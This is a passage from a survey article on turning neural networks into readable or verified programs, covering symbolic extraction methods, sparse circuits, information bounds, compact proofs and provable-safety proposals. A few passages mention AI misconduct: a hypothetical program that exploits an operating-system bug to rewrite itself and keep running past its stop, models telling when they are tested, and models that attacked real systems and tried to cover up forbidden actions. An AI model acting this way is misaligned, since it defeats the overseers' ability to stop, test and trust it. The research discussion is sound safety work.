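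MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the 62 from examples and missed 13 that MIPS solved. However, Michaud and colleagues had already excluded from the 62 every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and 13 of the 32 tasks MIPS solved only involve copying a number or adding up the last few. MIPS found a program for running totals modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

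Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the table. Others came from networks that don't have separate states. For example, a network may keep a continuous tally to find the most frequent number in a list. Labelling also takes far more computation with each added bit, because MIPS tries every way of matching bit strings to clusters. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

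### A transformer built for translation

The work that led to automatic extraction from transformers began with RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its basic operations correspond to those of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, converts RASP programs into transformer weights. Transformer Programs, from the same year, go in the opposite direction. Researchers train a transformer under constraints strict enough that a fixed procedure can convert it into a program, usually one whose variables take a limited set of values.

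The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues builds on Transformer Programs but allows continuous values and aims for short algebraic formulas. It differs from an ordinary transformer in four ways:

- **Residual stream:** The stream is a list of separate numbers. Each component appends its output as a new entry, and nothing is added to an existing one, so features don't overlap as they do in superposition.
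- **Attention:** Each head points to a single position and copies one number from it unchanged.
- **Feed-forward layer:** The layer is a set of tiny networks. Each reads two entries from the list and appends one.
- **Annealing:** Every choice of an entry or a position starts as a weighted mixture and gradually hardens into a single pick.

Annealing is necessary because gradient descent can't improve a hard choice, since a small change in the scores usually has no effect. The standard remedy is to divide the scores by a temperature before applying softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at a temperature of 10, so all three options influence the result. At a temperature of 0.1, the first option has more than 99.99% of the weight. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training. They also add random noise and gradually switch to a variant of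 softmax that can give weights of exactly zero.

After training, they test whether each head always looks a fixed number of places back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They run PySR on each of the tiny networks, an easy search because there are only two variables. Finally, they work backwards from the output, substituting these descriptions until only the original inputs remain.

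Their parity example shows the result. The inputs are 0s and 1s, and the model should output 1 if exactly one of the last two is a 1. Let x be the current input and y the previous one. Two heads both fetch y, and one tiny network computes

v = 3.57·(x − 0.41)·(y − 0.41) − 0.61

The output is −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10y + 0.07y, with one y term for each head. Multiplying out the first term gives −1.999xy + 0.820x + 0.820y + 0.006. Adding the rest gives

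0.990x + 0.990y − 1.999xy + 0.006

which is very nearly x + y − 2xy. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the extracted formula gives 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014, which round to the right answers. The printed coefficients are themselves rounded, so the actual program is closer still. Since only four inputs are possible, this check is complete. But (x − y)² gives the same four answers, so the data alone don't favour x + y − 2xy. The design of the network and the operators in the search do.

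Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this influence deliberately. For the larger of two numbers, the model normally learns y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the tiny networks, a head learned to point to the larger number instead. In a task about a spring, the model normally continues the sequence with

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When they hid the two latest values, it found yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which follows from applying the first rule twice.

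### Where the Discrete Transformer fails

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. By the figures that Zhang and colleagues give, MIPS solved 21 of the same 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillator, which MIPS cannot represent. Four programs fell short:

| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's mean squared error | Network's training loss |
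|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.98 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 112 | 112 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so the programs seem to be faithful copies of networks that had not learned their tasks. The division program may not do any division, because a program that always output one third would match its accuracy and almost match its error if a third of the right answers were 1 and the rest 0. The restrictions that made translation possible probably prevented these networks from learning.

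The benchmark also leaves out tasks whose rules don't fit PySR's ordinary operators, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Limiting the tiny networks to two inputs rules out others. A small model failed to learn the parity of the last three bits until Zhang and colleagues let the networks read three inputs. With four inputs, it learned the task less precisely, and results on two simpler tasks were worse than with two inputs. Choosing the number of inputs requires some idea of the answer, as does choosing the number of message components in a particle network.

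Some of the programs are also less general than they look. To compute a running total, the model reads ten numbers and then its own earlier answers. The extracted program adds the latest answer to the number nine places before it. That number is the correct one to add only because every sequence starts with exactly ten numbers, so the program would fail on eleven. A loop like the one MIPS extracts doesn't have this limitation.

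Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up expressive power for readability. An ordinary attention head can average over a whole text in one step, but a head that copies one number has to gather information gradually, so some computations would need more layers as the text gets longer. Their main models have one or two layers. They show that the design can include a soft averaging head and a head that looks up a value by its key, but somebody has to add each pattern to the list of hypotheses.

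### Sparse circuits and verified programs

OpenAI researchers tried a less drastic restriction in 2025. They kept the transformer's usual parts but trained it with most weights set to zero, so that each part connects to few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that setting more weights to zero makes a model of a given size easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing the model's size improves this trade-off.

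The models learned to predict Python code, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must also close with one. The clearest circuit for this task identifies which mark opened the string and repeats it at the end. It can do this with only two numbers per token. One is high for any quotation mark, which lets an attention head find the mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. The head then copies the second number.

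The researchers' forum summary, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes the circuits as global, meaning that one circuit explains the behaviour on every input, whereas an attribution graph holds for a single prompt. Many of the circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. The drawback is that the method produces new models and does not explain existing ones. A reader of the summary asked how the method would scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than "two neurons and two attention channels".

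*Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a project its author presented in an online post, tries to automate the last step, turning a circuit diagram into a program, for two of OpenAI's circuits. One circuit closes quotation marks and the other tracks bracket depth. The method first trains a tiny ReLU network to match the circuit exactly on every short sequence, typically five to ten tokens from a small alphabet. It then builds candidate Python programs from templates such as counters, toggles and small state machines. A solver, a program that decides whether any input can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, looks for a sequence on which the candidate and the ReLU network disagree. It either finds one, which eliminates the candidate, or proves that none exists.

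A program that passes matches the circuit exactly on every input in the stated domain. But the domain is tiny, because four different tokens make only about a million sequences of length ten, few enough for a computer to test one by one without a solver. A vocabulary of 50,000 makes about 10⁴⁷. The templates also restrict the result to mechanisms that the author thought of in advance. Because researchers prune the circuit out of a larger model before the proof begins, the proof does not cover what the rest of the model contributes to the same prediction.

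## What translating a whole large model would require

Each of the translated transformers had one narrow task, and often so few possible inputs that a computer could check them all. A language model has no single task and far too many inputs. A complete translation of one would need:

1. variables that a person can interpret, in place of the unnamed entries of the residual stream
2. a surrogate for every feed-forward layer and attention head, including a rule for where each head attends
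3. errors that stay small when all the surrogates run together
4. a result that someone can read, or at least search and check in parts
5. a proof that the translation agrees with the model, or a test strict enough to take its place.

Researchers have met most of these requirements in small networks or single components, but never all of them in a language model. The third requirement is already a problem with feed-forward layers alone. Replacing ten of Qwen's layers together raised perplexity about four times as much as the sum of the increases from replacing each one separately.

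Testing a translation is much easier than proving that it matches the model, but it guarantees less. If the two choose the same next token on a million random prompts, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about three prompts in a million. There could still be up to about 3,000 disagreements a day in a service that answers a billion prompts daily, and the result would not cover prompts unlike those in the sample.

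### A translation exists in logic

A transformer is already a closed-form expression, so some exact formula always exists. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a stronger result in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*. They showed that for any transformer that classifies texts, one fixed sentence of a simple logic gives the same answer as the transformer on texts of every length.

The logic combines conditions on the text with "and", "or", "not", "for some position" and "for every position". For example, this sentence is true if an "a" appears somewhere before a "b":

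∃i [ b(i) ∧ ∃j [ j ≤ i ∧ a(j) ] ]

In words, some position i holds a "b" and some position j, no later than i, holds an "a". Merrill and Sabharwal also allow a majority quantifier, M, which is true if at least half of all positions meet a condition. "M i. b(i)" means that at least half the letters are "b". Ordinary logic cannot express this, but an attention head can compute it by averaging over the whole text.

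"Log-precision" means that the number of bits in each stored number can grow with the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, a head could not spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, because each position's share would round to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that common 16-bit numbers allow even attention over about 100 million tokens, so this limit is remote in practice.

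The proof replaces each component of the transformer with a circuit of simple gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Longer text requires more gates, but the number of steps from input to output stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal connect these circuits as the transformer connects its components, then apply a 1990 theorem that any such family of circuits has an equivalent sentence in the logic.

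They suggest that such sentences could be easier to interpret than a network, because each part of a sentence is a condition on the text, while a layer maps one unnamed vector to another. But the theorem does not guarantee a short sentence, and even a short formula can explain little. One consequence of the theorem is that, for any input, the transformer's answer equals a single binary digit of a/b, where a and b are whole numbers that depend on the transformer and the input. The formula a/b is short, but a and b have to encode the entire computation.

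The result extends to next-token prediction, but not to a model that reads its own earlier output, as a chatbot does. Merrill and Sabharwal leave the translation of real transformers to future work.

### How long a faithful translation must be

A translation cannot be shorter than the information it has to reproduce, so its minimum length depends on how much the model stores. There are only 2ⁿ different n-bit descriptions. If training could have left a model with any of 2ⁿ different sets of facts, nearly all of those possible models need a description of about n bits or more, whatever language the translator uses.

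Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48, not counting the name. The researchers then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to reproduce what the models had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 60 million of these biographies.

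In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much each model shortened the best encoding of its training data. If 1,000 random bits can be written in 400 with the model's help, the model must store the other 600. As they added data, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised this only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no additional data.

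The table applies these rates to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It assumes that the translation uses 32 different symbols, each worth at most 5 bits, with 3,000 symbols on a page.

| What the translation contains | Bits per parameter | Total size | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate | 2 | 375 megabytes | 200,000 |
| Random data, at the rate of Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 675 megabytes | 360,000 |
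| All the weights, as 16-bit numbers | 16 | 3 gigabytes | 1.6 million |

A faithful translation of a full model could therefore be at most about four to eight times shorter than the weights themselves.

These figures are for models filled to capacity, and a real model may store less. The capacities that Morris and colleagues list come from models with at most 6.9 million parameters, so applying them to a model with 1.5 billion is a large extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two studies as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in small transformers that memorised random labels. At that rate the translation would still fill 80,000 pages. A model that used a tenth of the capacity in the table's first row would need 20,000 pages.

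An approximate translation can be shorter, but only by leaving something out. If it leaves out rare facts, its average error may stay small while it gets those facts wrong every time.

### Stored facts and procedures

A long description can be easy to understand. A telephone directory has hundreds of pages, but people can learn to use it in a minute. A translated language model might likewise consist of a large database and a much shorter program that uses it.

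A procedure can be far shorter than the answers it produces. A table of all sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while the rule for addition fits on one line. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text containing the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model could memorise the number, but it wouldn't need to store it if it could calculate it. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models memorised less about particular passages and learned more general patterns.

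Nobody knows how long the program would be. The length bound does not rule out a short one, and the five cosines for modular addition show that a network can learn a procedure with a compact description. But that network had to learn only one procedure, while a language model may have to learn a great many, each with its own exceptions.

Separating the program from the database could also be difficult. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no feed-forward layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so a translator could not rely on finding facts in the feed-forward layers and procedures in the attention heads. Some rules also contain facts, such as Friedman and colleagues' rule that promotes "English" after a Canadian city unless the city is Montreal. A translator would have to decide whether thousands of such exceptions belong in the program or the database.

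### How long the search would take

If every formula were as easy to find as a force law, computing time would be a minor problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 feed-forward layers with 1,536 outputs each, and SymTorch fits a separate formula to every output:

28 × 1,536 = 43,008 searches

If each one took ten minutes, as a force law did for Tan and colleagues, one machine would take about 300 days and 1,000 machines about seven hours. Translating the attention heads would add little to the cost. Hayes and colleagues paid about nine cents per program, although their programs describe only where a head attends.

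The estimate fails because a ten-minute search works only when the output depends on a few variables. Each of Qwen's outputs depends on all 1,536 inputs, which is far too many to search, and reducing them to 32 numbers discarded most of what the layers do.

A sparse dictionary might provide better variables, since only a few dozen features are active at any position, but it would require more searches. The largest transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer, so 28 layers would need about 4.6 million searches. If each search took ten minutes, a thousand machines could finish in about a month. However, different features are active at different positions, so a formula that holds for every text may still need thousands of variables. Finding a set of variables in which each output has only a few causes would help much more than adding computing power.

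### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Even a complete set of formulas would still have to be tested for how well it explains the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that converts an explanation into a proof that the network reaches some minimum accuracy. A good explanation should give a short proof and a high guaranteed accuracy. Wu and colleagues later applied this test to networks that combine permutations.

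Two extreme cases show why both measures matter. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes a very long time and requires no understanding. An empty proof takes no time but guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. On average, the attention score rises by 1.236 each time the number increases by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. Given 20, 31, 30 and 7, the head would put about 77% of its attention on 31.

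The researchers turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. The table shows three of them, with the minimum accuracy each guarantees, averaged over all the models.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million sequences | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate what the head attends to from what it copies, and check a reduced set of sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
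| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The models are equally accurate in all three cases. The guarantee falls because a proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

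Assuming the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out can severely weaken a proof, even when the explanation is nearly right. In the part of the network that determines attention, the main pattern was about 620 times stronger than the next. Yet some proofs that simplified the network and put only a crude limit on the remainder guaranteed an accuracy of just 0.0003%. The leftover parts looked like noise, and the researchers had to allow for the most harmful combination because they didn't know how the noise in different places combined. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs.

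The obstacle is likely to grow with depth. Suppose we can prove only that each layer enlarges an incoming error by at most half. The proven limit on an error of 0.001 would then grow to about 57 after 27 more layers, although in practice most errors might cancel. A proof about a language model would also need precise definitions of good performance and of the texts the proof covers. Gross and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to other input distributions and to the loss used in training language models.

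*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. A faithful translation would be useless if it were as long as the network and no easier to reason about, and it would not shorten the proof. A poor result is harder to interpret than a good one, since the explanation may be wrong or nobody may have found a good way to bound the remaining errors.

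### Extracting knowledge into verified code

The main practical argument for attempting a translation is that conventional software is easier to verify than a network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using neural networks to learn but not to run anything powerful. People would specify what a system must and must not do. AI would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets the specification. Secure hardware would run only code that came with a valid proof.

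The proposal relies on two observations. The first is that networks learn well because small changes to their weights change performance gradually, which gradient descent can follow. This advantage no longer matters after training, so ordinary code might then do the same job equally well. The second is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line program that can check any proof in standard mathematics. With such a checker, people could trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

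They describe two ways to get the code. A model could write down what it knows, as a scientist turns an intuition about falling objects into an equation. They worry that this may take human-level general intelligence, in which case the method would become available only after the systems it is meant to make safe. Alternatively, another AI could examine the trained network and extract its algorithms. This would require translating the whole network, which they expect automation to speed up.

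In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. Cats cannot code, and people can put a modest fraction of what they know into programs, so a more intelligent system might export a larger share. This is plausible for explicit reasoning but has little direct evidence. Even if the share grows, the amount left behind could grow too. If one model exports 20% of what it knows, and a successor that knows ten times as much exports 60%, the successor leaves five times as much behind.

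Progress on verifying code is easier to measure. Tegmark reports that AI systems proved that existing code met its specification in 96% of attempts, up from 68% a year earlier. When they had to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, by late 2026 language models were making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale.

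This changes some of the five requirements more than others. AI can now propose programs for thousands of components, test them and look for proofs, so the shortage of expert labour matters less than it did when specialists spent months on one small network. AI can also search for better variables. But it cannot make a description shorter than the information in it, and a proof about a network must still account for any part that remains unexplained.

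### Writing a new program is not translating the model

In most successes with verified code, people produce a new program for a skill instead of translating the model that has it. For example, someone can ask a language model that sorts lists to write a sorting program, along with a proof that the program always returns the same items in the right order. The program can then replace the model for that task without anyone learning how the model sorts. The model itself may use a different method that fails on long lists.

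Rewriting avoids the length bound because a sorting program does not have to contain the capitals of the world or the plots of novels. The program also does not have to reproduce the model's behavior, only meet the specification. Rewriting therefore suits tasks with clear rules, such as controlling access to a computer, one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples.

Rewriting does not help with questions about the model itself. A verified sorting program gives no evidence about whether a model will deceive its users. Rewriting also needs a specification. A sentence is enough to specify sorting, but nobody has a formal definition of a tactful letter or a fair summary. A network can learn to write these from examples without a definition, but a translator could check the extracted code only against the network's own behaviour.

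### Objections to provable safety

Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, considers specification the first difficulty. The rules of chess define everything a chess program needs, but a rule against killing people requires a formal definition of a person in terms of the system's inputs. Mayer also notes that interpretability lags far behind what models can do, and that extracting readable algorithms could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

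Mayer also objects that a proof about a program can leave out the system it runs on. A program proven to stop within a day might still exploit a bug in the operating system, change its own code and keep running. Tegmark and Omohundro partly answer this in their plan, which also calls for verified operating systems and hardware. That makes the project much larger, though, and they list tamper detection and reliable sensors as unsolved problems.

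The plan also requires training the original network, which means running an unproven system before any safe replacement exists. If that network is dangerous, it could do harm before anyone proves the replacement safe, unless the training takes place under strict controls.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is necessary. Because a computer has finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. But a property can be true and have a proof that is far too long to write down, so failing to find a proof would not show that a system is unsafe. For the task with four numbers, trying every input took 141 trillion operations, and a language model has vastly more possible inputs.

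Even if a network can be converted into a readable form, people may not have been able to find that form without the network. In the discussion of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that any ReLU network has an exact equivalent as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. But the tree may be astronomically large, and a program that searched directly for trees might never find it.

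Another participant replied that programmers had handwritten respectable rules for judging chess positions before networks replaced them, so direct design might be slow but not hopeless. The original argument counts against building the readable version from scratch, but not against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which trains a network first. The particle experiments support that order, since the trained network split one impossible search into two feasible ones.

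### Whether to aim for complete understanding

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether complete reverse engineering is a sensible goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and would instead choose problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, measuring its progress on them by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, described Anthropic's work on whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet can tell when it is being tested as an influential example. Researchers can study that question without a formula for every layer.

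Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, makes the strongest recent case for trying to translate a whole model. Cammarata helped to find some of the early evidence for superposition and now believes that researchers misread it. On this view, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually began by responding to one idea and then expanded to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

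From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak responses get.

If this is right, the model's own neurons could provide the meaningful variables that a translation needs, with no separate dictionary. This would also fit Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. But describing a neuron's main role doesn't provide a formula for its activity, as Paulo and Belrose found when they tried to predict a transcoder's features from written explanations. Qwen2.5-1.5B also has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, so even if only 2–4% of them could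 not be explained, the translation would have 5,000 to 10,000 gaps.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, describes sharp disagreement over the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher can recognise what most neurons respond to without being able to say how they produce an answer together.

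Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3 that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

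Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency rather than whether a complete account is possible. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss what it is doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators need to know what a model was representing at a particular moment and which parts of its situation affected the decision. A partial explanation can provide that now, while a translation of the whole model might take years and still be too long to search for the relevant rule.
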